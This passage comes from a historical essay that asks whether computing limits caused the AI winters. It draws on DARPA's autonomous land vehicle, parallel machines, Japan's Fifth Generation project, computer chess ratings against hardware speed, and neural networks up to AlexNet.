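| Task | Estimated requirement |
|---|---|
| Vision for a vehicle driving at up to 60 km/h | 10 to 100 billion instructions per second |
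| Navigation for the same vehicle | 6,500 rules, applied 7,000 times per second |
| Recognising a pilot's spoken commands | 40 million instructions per second |
| Recognising 10,000 words from any speaker | 20 billion instructions per second |
| Battle management | 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions per second |

The most powerful conventional computers of 1983 ran 30 to 40 million instructions per second, so vision required computers 250 to about 3,300 times as fast. Expert systems had 2,000 rules on average and applied 50 to 100 of them per second. The computers also had to fit in 15 cubic feet inside the vehicle and use less than a kilowatt.

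DARPA expected better circuits to speed up conventional machines by only 20 to 30 percent a year. At 25 percent a year, a 250-fold gain would take about 25 years and a 3,300-fold gain about 36. The agency wanted results within a decade, so it bet on parallel computers, in which many processors work on a problem at the same time.

The planners thought the vehicle's vision would eventually need a trillion operations per second, which they called a million-fold improvement. But they also wrote that affordable machines ran at less than 100 million operations per second, which would make the necessary improvement ten-thousand-fold or somewhat more. The million-fold figure would be consistent with starting from a 1 MIPS machine, the speed Moravec gives for an ordinary AI laboratory of the time.

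In one experiment, a university robot that steered itself along a corridor needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre. To travel at 60 km/h with the same program, it would have needed a computer 15,000 times as fast. If computer speeds doubled every two years, they would take about 28 years to increase that much.

### How the land vehicle drove

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle in August 1984. The fullest account is *Strategic Computing*, by the historians Roland and Shiman (2002). DARPA commissioned their study but never gave them full access to its records, so they relied partly on documents that former employees had kept at home.

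The eight-ton vehicle had eight wheels and a video camera in front. One program found the edges of the road in each picture and calculated a line of points along its centre. Another compared these points with earlier ones to check whether they were plausible, then plotted a path. A third compared the vehicle's position with the path and adjusted the steering and brakes.

In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of fairly straight road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h. It produced 238 descriptions of the road, one every four and a half seconds, and had to estimate its course in between. At 60 km/h it would have travelled 74 metres between descriptions. The speeds in DARPA's plan clearly required much faster computing.

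DARPA claimed that this was already 100 times as fast as any earlier autonomous vehicle. Yet Martin had used components it could buy immediately, including a commercial image processor and several single-board computers similar to personal computers. The task was also much easier than avoiding obstacles, and the rules let the vehicle drive without its camera for up to a quarter of the course.

| Date | Planned or required | Result |
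|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | One kilometre of road at low speed | About 3.5 km/h, with 86% of the distance under visual control |
| November 1985 | 10 km/h on straight road, 3 km/h on a sharp curve | Passed |
| November 1987 | Top speed of 20 km/h, average of 10 km/h | Top speed of 20 km/h, average of 14 km/h |
| 1989 | 20 km across desert at up to 10 km/h | DARPA had cancelled the project |
| 1990 | 50 km of paved and unpaved road at up to 50 km/h | DARPA had cancelled the project |

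The vehicle stayed on schedule, but in its first three tests it reached only a third of the 60 km/h in the original plan.

### What went wrong on the road

Seeing the road was much harder than anyone at Martin or DARPA had expected. The vision program's results varied from day to day as the light changed. Dirt that heavy vehicles had tracked onto the tarmac hid the edge of the road. In autumn the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the surface, and shadows and repair patches caused further errors. Time's report on the prototype, *Over Hill, over Dale*, describes a vehicle that confused shadows with logs and got mixed up at intersections.

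Researchers at the University of Maryland wrote a series of road-following methods, each of which worked only in some conditions. The first did well in the laboratory but sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed that the ground was flat, so it ran quickly but failed on hills. The third could handle hills but not curves. The fourth solved that problem but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, so Martin had to postpone it.

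This sequence supports both sides of the argument about computing power. A faster computer in 1985 would have let Martin use the fourth method, and Maryland might have found it sooner with quicker experiments. But the first three methods failed because they relied on wrong assumptions about roads, which more speed would not have corrected. Carnegie Mellon researchers still believed in 1991 that no single vision system could handle every kind of road.

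Better sensors could replace some of the computing. A robot can work out distances by comparing pictures from two cameras, but the National Academies' *Historical Perspective* describes this as computationally prohibitive at the time. Laser range finders measure distance directly, with much less calculation. By November 1985 Martin had fitted one to the vehicle, which used it to find the road as well as obstacles.

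The faster computers came late. Martin compared more than 200 machines in a study that lasted until 1986. Martin chose several for the next version of the vehicle, including Warp, a parallel computer from Carnegie Mellon that arrived only in the summer of 1987. That summer the vehicle drove across open country for the first time, around gullies and bushes, on a route its own software had planned. Roland and Shiman credit a general overhaul that included better software, a new engine and chassis, and new computers, so it is unclear how much Warp contributed.

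### Why DARPA dropped the vehicle

On 6 November 1987, the day after the vehicle exceeded its required average speed, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met at the test site to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven". He complained that the company spent much of its time looking for existing techniques to get it through the next demonstration instead of using the programme's new research.

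DARPA had caused this itself by adding extra demonstrations, perhaps to impress Congress at budget time. It had also signed some contracts for vision research a year or more after hiring Martin, although the vehicle was supposed to use that research. After the review, the agency quietly dropped the remaining targets and kept the vehicle as a test bed for other researchers, few of whom wanted to use it.

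The first phase had cost over $13 million, and the test bed and related work would cost another $5 to $6 million a year. The army, the intended customer, had no requirement for robot combat vehicles. One officer objected that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after the official who had championed it left the agency.

DARPA's computing office also got a new head, Jack Schwartz, in November 1987. He wanted to back only the most promising technologies, did not think AI was one of them, and cut its funding deeply. The vehicle had recently made its best runs, so a lack of progress does not explain the timing of the cut. Schwartz may have judged, reasonably, that the vehicle was still far from military use, but that had been just as true when DARPA started funding it.

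### The Connection Machine

DARPA also supported the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis had developed from his doctoral research at MIT. His company, Thinking Machines, originally designed it for AI and released the first model in 1986. The largest version had 65,536 simple processors, each handling one bit at a time. The second model, the CM-2, followed in 1987, and a few AI laboratories received versions with 4,096 processors.

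Moravec got his disappointing 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of his desktop workstation, on one of these smaller versions. During a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992, he tried to run a program that turned a robot's sensor readings into a map. He told Hanson that he arranged the program in half a dozen ways without making it any faster. The sensor readings formed one grid and the map another. The program had to line them up repeatedly, and each time the processors had to exchange data through slow connections.

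A simple model shows why more processors would not have helped much. Suppose a parallel machine does the calculating k times as fast as a desktop computer, but also spends a fraction c of the desktop's total running time on moving data. It is then faster overall by a factor of

1 / (1/k + c).

If k is 10 and c is 0.4 (both invented figures), the machine is only twice as fast, which matches Moravec's result. Even with infinitely fast processors, it would be only two and a half times as fast.

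The CM-2 worked very well on problems that fit a single regular grid, such as calculating the stresses in a solid object. Moravec said that other AI users had the same difficulties he did and that the machines in their laboratories sat mostly idle. A later model, the CM-5, had more flexible connections and would have been more useful, but the smallest version cost a few million dollars, more than any AI project he knew could afford. He would have preferred a second workstation for his own program.

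### Japan's inference machines

MITI and Japanese computer companies set up an institute in Tokyo, ICOT, to run the Fifth Generation project. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which people write facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by proving a statement from them. For example, one rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. Applying such a rule once is roughly one logical inference.

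A typical workstation of the early 1980s could make about 100,000 logical inferences per second. ICOT planned to build a prototype within ten years that could make 100 million to a billion, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. If speed doubled every two years, an ordinary workstation would be 32 times as fast by 1992. Matching the planned prototype would then take 31 to 310 of these faster workstations, working together without losing any time to communication.

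Logic programs were hard to divide among processors. In an ordinary logic program, the computer may try one rule, reach a dead end, and go back to try another. Keeping track of the alternatives becomes very complicated when hundreds of processors explore them at once. The project's language, KL1, avoided this through committed choice, in which the program discarded the other rules for good as soon as one passed an initial test.

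Committed choice made parallel work practical, but a program could miss an answer that followed from its own rules. Programmers who wanted a full search had to organise it themselves. The Fifth Generation project had chosen logic partly because a computer could search for proofs automatically, and it lost much of that advantage by adapting the method to fast hardware.

Even on a machine that met the target, a blind search with ten choices at each step would have reached only three or four steps further.

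ICOT completed five parallel inference machines. Researchers used them for a database system, a theorem prover and a program that reasoned about legal cases, none of which led to commercial success. The machines had no obvious buyers, since ordinary workstations had overtaken much of the specialised hardware. The project had cost just under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million, when it ended in 1994.

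MITI's own evaluation committee credited the project with major contributions, particularly in removing obstacles to parallel software and in processing large collections of knowledge. The committee had a strong interest in justifying the money, so it probably overstated the results. Most of the American participants whom Roland and Shiman met believed that Strategic Computing had made a historic contribution to the development of computers. In both countries, participants rated the programmes' contribution to computing more highly than outsiders did, and their main claim was not that machines had become intelligent.

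### What did work

Speech recognition met its targets under Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman attribute this partly to the more powerful computers that advances in chip design had made possible, and report that the results went into the pilot's assistant. Statistical methods also improved in the same years, so faster hardware was not the only cause. Still, speech researchers had a promising method, received faster machines and made the progress that the compute-starvation account predicts.

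Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle, Navlab, outlasted Martin's. The researchers began with a converted Chevrolet van in 1986 because they could not get enough time on the larger vehicle. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres per second. They kept the speed low so that they could try risky methods without worrying about failing in front of the press. Its successor, an army vehicle they built in the 1990s with new military funding, reached 100 km/h on a highway, above the 60 km/h in DARPA's plan.

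Navlab-II used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely disregarded. For the next version, Carnegie Mellon used a Honda Accord with a commercial notebook computer. Even if the notebook was ten times as fast as Moravec's 1992 workstation, it had only a fiftieth of the power in DARPA's lowest estimate for vehicle vision. The comparison shows that a different method on an easier task could need far less computing than the planners had assumed, but it is not a fair test of the whole estimate, which also covered landmarks, obstacles and open country.

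In 1991 the US military began using the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), a program that Strategic Computing had funded. Planners used it in the Gulf War to check quickly whether they could move troops and supplies as proposed. According to an often repeated claim, by 1995 DART had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous thirty years. That figure is doubtful because it depends on a guess about what the military would have spent without the program, but the users clearly found DART valuable.

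The navy also valued its battle management system. The Pacific Fleet's headquarters used the test version as if it were finished and worked with DARPA to improve it. Roland and Shiman consider it the most successful of the original applications. Like DART, it had users who wanted it and a well-defined job, both of which Martin's vehicle lacked.

### Was it a fair test?

The two programmes delivered new parallel computers but little of the general machine intelligence that their planners had hoped for. Most AI programs never benefited from the new hardware, so it is too simple to conclude that AI received faster computers and failed anyway. Moravec found that the CM-2, despite its enormous theoretical power, ran a particular program only twice as fast as a workstation.

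This reply is consistent with the claim that AI programs were short of computing power, but it weakens the case for spending more on hardware because it implies that someone also had to find ways to divide AI problems among processors. Saul Amarel, who became head of DARPA's computing office in 1985, thought at the time that the programme was putting too much effort into hardware and too little into algorithms and software.

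The delays are an even better reason to doubt the test. Martin had its Warp computers for only a few months before DARPA ended the vehicle's development. The agency had started the applications and the hardware at the same time, so Martin had to begin with whatever computers it could buy. A programme testing whether faster machines help would deliver the machines first and then give researchers a few years to use them.

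Defenders of the compute-starvation account can also argue that the new computers were still far too weak for vision. According to Time, the vehicle needed an onboard processor about ten times as powerful as existing supercomputers. Some later evidence supports them. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, credits computing power with the progress of later robot vehicles, which performed 20 billion decimal operations per second. That is within the range DARPA estimated in 1983, although a decimal operation is not quite the same as an instruction. These vehicles could exceed 112 km/h on a well-marked road in good weather. On rough dirt trails, while avoiding obstacles, they managed only about 32 km/h, well short of 60 km/h, even with roughly the computing power DARPA had asked for and two decades of better methods.

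These replies do little to explain why the generic expert systems failed. DARPA had paid two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to build tools that would combine all the reasoning methods its researchers were developing and work for any application. The companies never produced a version that the applications could use. Amarel came to think that there was "no single universal mechanism for problem solving" and that each kind of problem needed its own design. The combined tools failed because the methods did not fit together, not because processors were too slow.

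The programmes are therefore evidence against DARPA's starting assumption that existing methods needed only faster computers. They do not show that computers were fast enough, and for vision they almost certainly were not. DARPA went on pursuing faster hardware after it had cut the AI research that the hardware was supposed to serve. Its leaders let Strategic Computing fade away and turned to high-performance computing for large numerical problems, as Roland and Shiman describe in a passage that Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM.

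## Computer chess through both downturns

Most AI programs were stuck at about 1 MIPS, and computer chess was the main exception. Chess programs ran on ever faster machines through both winters, and their games against rated opponents gave researchers a continuous measure of skill. Chess is therefore the best available example of how a field developed when its hardware kept improving.

The measure is the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength calculated from results. A player rated x points above an opponent can expect to score

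1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

of the points, counting a draw as half. An advantage of 200 points gives about 76 percent. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives 2200 as the usual threshold for a master and 2500 as the requirement for a grandmaster. Only a few players have ever passed 2800.

### How a chess program chooses a move

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies to a chosen depth, then scores the resulting positions. It mostly counts pieces, with one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen, and adjusts for factors such as king safety. It then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move, a method called minimax. Ensmenger (2011) points out in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence* that only the scoring formula requires much knowledge of chess.

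A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, so the search faces the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described. Regan estimates that alpha-beta pruning cuts the effective number of choices to about six. A computer six times as fast can then look one step (a move by one side) further ahead. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, had it play against versions of itself that searched less deeply, and found that each extra step was worth about 200 rating points. By these figures, a tenfold increase in speed would add about 257 points (200 / log10(6)). A follow-up experiment found smaller gains beyond seven steps.

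Ensmenger writes that minimax programs improve linearly with processing power. More precisely, their ratings rise by roughly the same amount each time their speed doubles, so exponential hardware progress produces steady gains. Each doubling adds 60 to 75 points, and the faster version scores around 60 percent against the slower one, a small but easily visible improvement. Ensmenger contrasts this constant, measurable progress with the rest of AI, which generally failed to live up to its claims.

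### Why chess got faster machines

Manufacturers lent their best machines to chess programmers for publicity, because people had long treated the game as a test of intelligence. Moravec adds that the game's prestige attracted designers of special machines. In 1965, however, Alexander Kronrod had to justify his use of costly computer time at a Soviet physics institute, and he did so by calling chess the "drosophila" of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study.

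Chess also suited special hardware, because the rules never change and a program repeats the same few operations millions of times. At Carnegie Mellon in the mid-1980s, Feng-hsiung Hsu put a program's move generator onto a custom chip, even though the program already ran on one of the fastest Sun workstations. The result, ChipTest, could examine 50,000 positions a second, according to the 1997 article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*. Its successor, Deep Thought, reached about 700,000. Part of the team then moved to IBM and built Deep Blue, which averaged 200 million in 1997.

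Moravec estimates that Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3 million MIPS computer, while its general-purpose processors provided only about 1,000 MIPS. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives each chip's speed as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. If the 480 chips had divided the work perfectly, they could have examined about a billion positions a second, some five times what they achieved. IBM could accept this waste because, unlike the makers of Lisp machines, it did not have to sell its special hardware in competition with ordinary computers.

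### Ratings during the two winters

The table lists the leading programs for which Regan gives both a rating and an estimate of how well they played. For the estimates, he used a much stronger modern program to evaluate each move and converted the size of the errors into a rating. Deep Blue played too few games for a reliable rating, so the table gives it roughly the peak rating of Garry Kasparov, the world champion it narrowly beat.

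| Year | Program | Rating | Estimate from the quality of its moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2050 (for the later Chess 4.9) | 2120 ± 490 |
| 1983 | Belle | About 2200 | 2180 ± 300 |
| 1988 | HiTech | Just over 2400 | 2495 ± 270 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2552 | 2780 ± 230 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | About 2850 | 2850 ± 190 |

The little data available for the first winter suggests that chess programs kept improving. David Levy, an International Master rated 2380, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He later wrote that no program before 1977 had been good enough to make a formal challenge worthwhile, and that Chess 4.5's success changed his mind. He won his bet in 1978 against Chess 4.7, which scored one and a half points. Chess programs therefore became serious opponents for a strong player in the middle of the supposed winter. In 1989 Deep Thought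 beat Levy in all four games.

Moravec's chart starts with a rating of about 800 in 1956. Ratings rose by almost 60 points a year from then to Chess 4.9, by about 50 a year from 1978 to 1988, and by about 33 a year in the nine years between Deep Thought and Deep Blue. Progress at the top slowed during the second winter even though the number of positions examined per second grew nearly 300-fold in those nine years, doubling about every thirteen months. Each tenfold increase in speed brought only about 120 points, roughly half of what the earlier experiments implied. This fits the follow-up to the Belle experiment, which had found smaller gains from deeper searches.

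Programs on ordinary computers do not show the same slowdown. A Swedish association has rated them since 1984 by playing them against one another. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the best rating at the end of each year up to 2018 and finds no sudden jump worth ten years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years and came around when the association introduced both faster computers and a strong new program. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) reports that the list starts at 1631 in 1984 and that programs on personal computers passed the best human players by 2005. That implies a gain of 55 to 60 points a year through the second winter. The list's ratings are only loosely comparable with human ratings, but they show no visible slowdown to match the collapse of the AI industry after 1987.

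### How much came from computing power

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected ratings and speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year. Computing power, measured in positions examined per second, grew by 38 percent a year, doubling about every 26 months. Across 31 programs, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, and differences in computing power statistically accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings.

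These figures are consistent. Growth of 38 percent a year is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that adds about 34 points a year, which leaves less than four points a year for everything else.

However, the 88 percent is not the share of progress that hardware caused. When hardware, programs and programmers' experience all improve together, a correlation with one of them includes the effects of the others. Suppose a tenfold increase in speed were worth only 120 points, so that faster hardware added 17 points a year, and better programming added another 17. Ratings would rise by 34 points a year while computing power rose by 0.14 of a tenfold increase. An analysis that compared only ratings and computing power would again find about 242 points per tenfold increase, and would attribute all the progress to hardware, although half came from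 programming.

The measure of computing power, positions examined per second, adds to the problem because it also rises when a programmer finds a quicker way to generate moves on the same machine. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their result implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use faster hardware.

They also ran a stricter test of whether larger increases in computing power went with larger increases in rating. A tenfold increase in computing power brought only 93 points, and computing power accounted for 3 percent of the variation. This is weak evidence against their argument, because programmers may need time to exploit a new machine. The test's typical error was also nearly 1,800 points, almost the gap between a beginner and the world champion, which suggests a problem with the data.

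Their main argument for causation is that researchers in these fields have run experiments showing that more computing improves results. In one such experiment, Ken Thompson varied the search depth of his chess program Belle and left the rest of the program unchanged. The Deep Blue team planned its hardware assuming that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points. At that rate, growth in computing power would account for 28 of the 37.6 points gained per year, or about three-quarters. The share might be lower, because games between versions of the same program can exaggerate the benefit of speed, and because the grandmaster-level machines of the 1990s gained less from added speed.

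Hippke (2021) separated the effects of hardware and software more directly in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of the program Stockfish. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast for chess over that period. With eight times the computing power, the old version gained 189 points, which closed half of the gap to the new version by one estimate and 30 percent by another. Better software therefore supplied between 50 and 70 percent of the progress. The old version needed about 32 times the computing power to match the new one.

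Hardware was probably the larger cause of progress over the whole history of computer chess, although software contributed more in some periods. If chess programs had run at the same speed from 1974 to 1987, as many AI programs did, their ratings would have been about 360 points lower at the Deep Blue team's rate. Deep Thought would have played at about Belle's level instead of a grandmaster's. The plateau in hardware could therefore have greatly slowed work that depended on search.

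### A modern program on a 1994 computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how well modern chess software would play on old hardware. Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, played 10,000 simulated matches against slowed-down versions of itself and older programs. Hippke slowed Stockfish by limiting how many positions it could examine, then used old speed tests to match each limit to a real machine. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level, an Elo rating of 2850, at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 100 MHz Intel 486, which went on sale in 1994, provides about 70 MIPS.

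A personal computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program. The personal computer would have needed about 40,000 times less computing power than Deep Blue, based on Moravec's estimate of Deep Blue's power. Hippke puts modern software's advantage over the best programs on ordinary computers of the time at 100-fold to 1,000-fold.

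Hippke's simulation gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory throughout, an amount Hippke later called almost unheard of on a 486 at the time. Participants in a forum discussion, *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, recalled that such machines usually had 4 to 8 megabytes. Less memory would lower the rating somewhat. Hippke also thought the speed estimates could be wrong by up to 50 percent, which at 242 rating points per tenfold increase in speed is only about 40 points. A program slightly weaker than Kasparov would still have been far stronger than most chess experts expected of a 1994 desktop computer.

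McCarthy had argued in 1976 that existing computers were fast enough for much more than anyone could program them to do. He would have been right about chess in 1994, but the experiment also supports Moravec's view that faster machines help people find better programs. Regan notes that programmers now set the weights in their scoring formulas through massive testing, which would have been very slow on the computers of 1994. Stockfish therefore relies on calculations done on later machines, even when it runs on an old one.

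Modern software would have helped less on the 1 MIPS machines that most AI laboratories had. If Stockfish gains 242 rating points per tenfold increase in computing speed, it would play at about 2400 on such a machine, close to Levy's rating in 1978. This estimate is probably too high, since Hippke found that the advantage of modern software shrinks on very slow computers.

### Passing the world champion

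At the end of 1988, soon after Deep Thought had beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen, Kasparov still said that no computer would ever beat him. He won his first match against Deep Blue in February 1996 by four points to two, although the machine won the opening game. In May 1997 an upgraded Deep Blue beat him by three and a half points to two and a half. (Thompson and colleagues date the champion's defeat to 1996, but that was only the single game.)

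A steady climb in rating changes the expected result of such a match only gradually. The figures in the table hold if the champion's strength stays the same and the machine gains 37.6 points a year.

| Machine's rating compared with the champion's | Machine's expected points in six games | Time from drawing level |
|---|---|---|
| 300 lower | 0.9 | 8 years before |
| 200 lower | 1.4 | 5 years before |
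| 100 lower | 2.2 | 3 years before |
| Equal | 3.0 | – |
| 100 higher | 3.8 | 3 years after |
| 200 higher | 4.6 | 5 years after |

Newspapers reported who won, and by that measure computer chess showed no progress for decades and then a sudden change within one week. But Deep Blue scored only one and a half points more in its six-game match in 1997 than in 1996, a difference that could easily be chance. From the quality of its moves, Regan estimated its rating at 2915 in 1996 and 2850 in 1997, each uncertain by about 200 points. These estimates do not show that the machine played better in the match it won.

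Later matches also suggest that computers overtook the best human players gradually. Computers drew with the new champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2002 and twice with Kasparov in 2003, before Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. These programs were not upgrades of Deep Blue, and they mostly ran on much cheaper hardware. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, then fell. There was less reason to pay for a faster machine once one had beaten the champion.

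### What chess leaves out

Even in chess, researchers disagreed about whether speed would be enough. In 1990 Hans Berliner, who had developed HiTech, and his colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu's group predicted that a deep enough search would reach a rating of 3400. Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between the two forecasts. Hsu treated speed as "secondary" when he designed its chips, and he built a sophisticated scoring formula into the hardware.

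In chess, however, a computer can generate much of the missing knowledge itself, because the rules contain everything that determines the result. In the 1970s Ken Thompson had a computer work out perfect play for every position with a king and queen against a king and rook. Chess players believed the rook had to stay near its king, but the computer found that the rook could often escape and hold out for up to 31 moves. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win such a position against Belle within the 50 moves the rules allowed. He failed the first time, studied the endgame extensively, and won the second time on the last permitted move.

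Faster hardware speeds up both the search and the testing of new ideas in chess, because a program can play thousands of test games overnight and the rules determine the winner. In a knowledge-limited task such as XCON's, people still have to supply the facts and check the answers. DEC's engineers decided which cable a new VAX computer needed, so XCON could not have worked it out by calculation, and experts took many hours to check its answers.

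Chess is an imperfect comparison for the rest of AI because it had fixed rules, complete information and an agreed measure of success, as well as faster machines. Its progress shows that AI research could benefit from exponentially improving hardware throughout both winters, but the same machines might have done much less for expert systems. Ensmenger argues that chess even drew researchers away from more widely useful methods, because the fast searches that won tournaments produced little theory that others could apply.

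## Neural networks from 1986 to 2012

The neural networks that now dominate AI use a training method that became popular in 1986, but they did not clearly beat other ways of recognising photographs until 2012. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it grew about 8,000-fold over that period. This is the strongest evidence for the view that a lack of computing power caused the AI winters, because a good method existed long before the hardware it needed.

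### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, usually in layers. If the network reads digits, its first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and its last layer has one neuron for each of the ten digits. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function f:

output = f(w1x1 + w2x2 + … + b),

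where b is an adjustable constant. Nobody writes rules for the network. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly after each example, so that the output moves closer to the right answer.

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s, had only one layer of adjustable weights. According to Communications of the ACM, it had 512 of them, connecting a 400-pixel camera to eight outputs. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single layer can recognise only a limited range of patterns. It cannot detect, for example, whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Extra layers remove this limit, but a weight in an early layer then affects the answer through many paths, so it is hard to work out how to adjust that weight.

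Backpropagation solves this problem by working backwards from the error. Take a network with one input x, one middle neuron h and one output y, and leave out the function f, so that h = w1x and y = w2h. If x is 1, w1 is 0.5 and w2 is 2, the output is 1. Suppose the right answer is 2.

Backpropagation starts at the output. A small increase in w2 raises the output by 0.5 times as much, because h is 0.5. A small increase in h raises the output by twice as much, because w2 is 2. Since x is 1, h rises by the same amount as w1, so an increase in w1 also raises the output by twice as much. Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the weight's effect on the output. If it moves each weight by a tenth of the product of these two, w2 becomes 2.05, w1 becomes 0.7 and the output rises to 1.435. Further rounds bring the output close to the target of 2.

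A large network works the same way, and the results for each layer feed into the calculation for the layer before it. Without backpropagation, a programmer could change each weight slightly and run the network again to see the effect. For a network with 9,760 weights, that takes 9,760 extra runs per example, whereas backpropagation finds all the effects in about the time of two extra runs. It therefore cuts the total calculation more than 3,000-fold.

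David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation in a 1986 article in *Nature*, but they did not discover it. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) also cites work by Paul Werbos from 1974 and Yann LeCun from 1985.

### Reading digits at Bell Labs

LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988 and applied backpropagation to handwritten postcodes. His group's 1989 network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small pictures of digits. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. Such a network has far fewer weights to learn, and if it learns to detect a stroke in one corner, it can detect the same stroke anywhere.

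Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network then misread 5 percent of the test digits. In a related paper, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues reported an error rate of 1 percent for a network that rejected about 9 percent of the digits as unclear. A post office can use such a system by having a person read the rejected envelopes.

In 1996 NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines. The journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, wrote that LeCun's system at one point read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States. Neural networks had this major commercial success in the middle of the second winter, when attendance at AI conferences was still falling. They also benefited from the cheap desktop computers that had ruined the market for Lisp machines, as IEEE Spectrum's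 *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* points out.

### The years at the margin

Neural networks succeeded with cheques but not with larger and more complex pictures, and many researchers moved to other methods, especially support vector machines, which find the boundary that separates two categories by the widest margin. LeCun, quoted in *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), later said that machine learning researchers had largely abandoned neural networks and widely thought that the networks' way of learning was unworkable. Understanding AI's writer studied AI at Princeton in 2008 and got the impression from both the lecture and the textbook that neural networks had become a backwater.

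Researchers had a technical reason to doubt deep networks. The error signal can shrink at every layer as backpropagation carries it towards the input. If each layer halves the signal, only about a five-hundredth of it remains after nine layers, and the early weights hardly change. Networks with many layers therefore seemed to work no better than shallow ones. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether deep networks failed or just needed more training time. This was hard to test when a single run took weeks or months.

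### Why graphics processors helped

The neurons in a layer do not depend on one another, so a computer can calculate all their outputs at the same time. An ordinary processor does most calculations in sequence. A graphics processor (GPU) contains hundreds of small units that work in parallel, because a video game has to calculate the colours of many pixels at once. Calculating either neuron outputs or pixel colours takes many simple multiplications and additions.

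GPUs also avoided the economic problem that had defeated the Lisp machine. Bell Labs and others worked on special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that such chips had too few customers to cover their cost. Gamers bought GPUs in large numbers, so neural network researchers got a fast parallel machine without paying for its design.

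At first, researchers had to write their calculations as graphics operations to run them on graphics processing units (GPUs), and in 2005 this brought only modest gains in speed. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia announced CUDA, a system for general programming on its GPUs. By 2009 some convolutional networks trained about 100 times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor, according to Cireşan and colleagues. That year Rajat Raina and colleagues trained a network with 100 million weights on GPUs, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025).

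Cireşan and colleagues used a GPU to train large networks with up to nine hidden layers (layers between input and output). They used the old backpropagation algorithm without the elaborate tricks that others had added. To create more examples, they slightly distorted the training pictures before every pass. The GPU ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as the ordinary processor in the same computer.

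Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of 10,000 digits, compared with 39 for the previous record. A difference of four digits could be chance, but plain backpropagation had at least matched much more complicated methods. Training took 114.5 hours on a GPU. It would have taken about six months without the GPU, and about ten years on the processors of the late 1990s, which were at least 20 times slower. Much of the apparent weakness of deep networks on this task came from too little training.

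Other results were improving before 2012. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) lists three handwriting competitions that neural networks won in 2009. Also in 2009, Hinton and two students needed only months to match a speech system that Microsoft had developed for over a decade.

### AlexNet

In 2012 Hinton entered the ImageNet competition with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and the judges counted an error if the right category was not among a program's five best guesses. The students' network, AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

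*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network that took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 GPUs, which cost about $500 each at release. The network had 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as a document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998, but its design was similar.

Training AlexNet took roughly 460 quadrillion (4.6 × 10^17) operations, which can be converted into time on older machines. Processing one picture takes about 1.43 billion operations, and calculating the weight changes takes about twice that. Training went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times.

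The table combines this total with several estimates of older machines' speed. The MIPS figures for typical computers come from Moravec and Carnegie Mellon and are based on one operation per instruction, which is generous.

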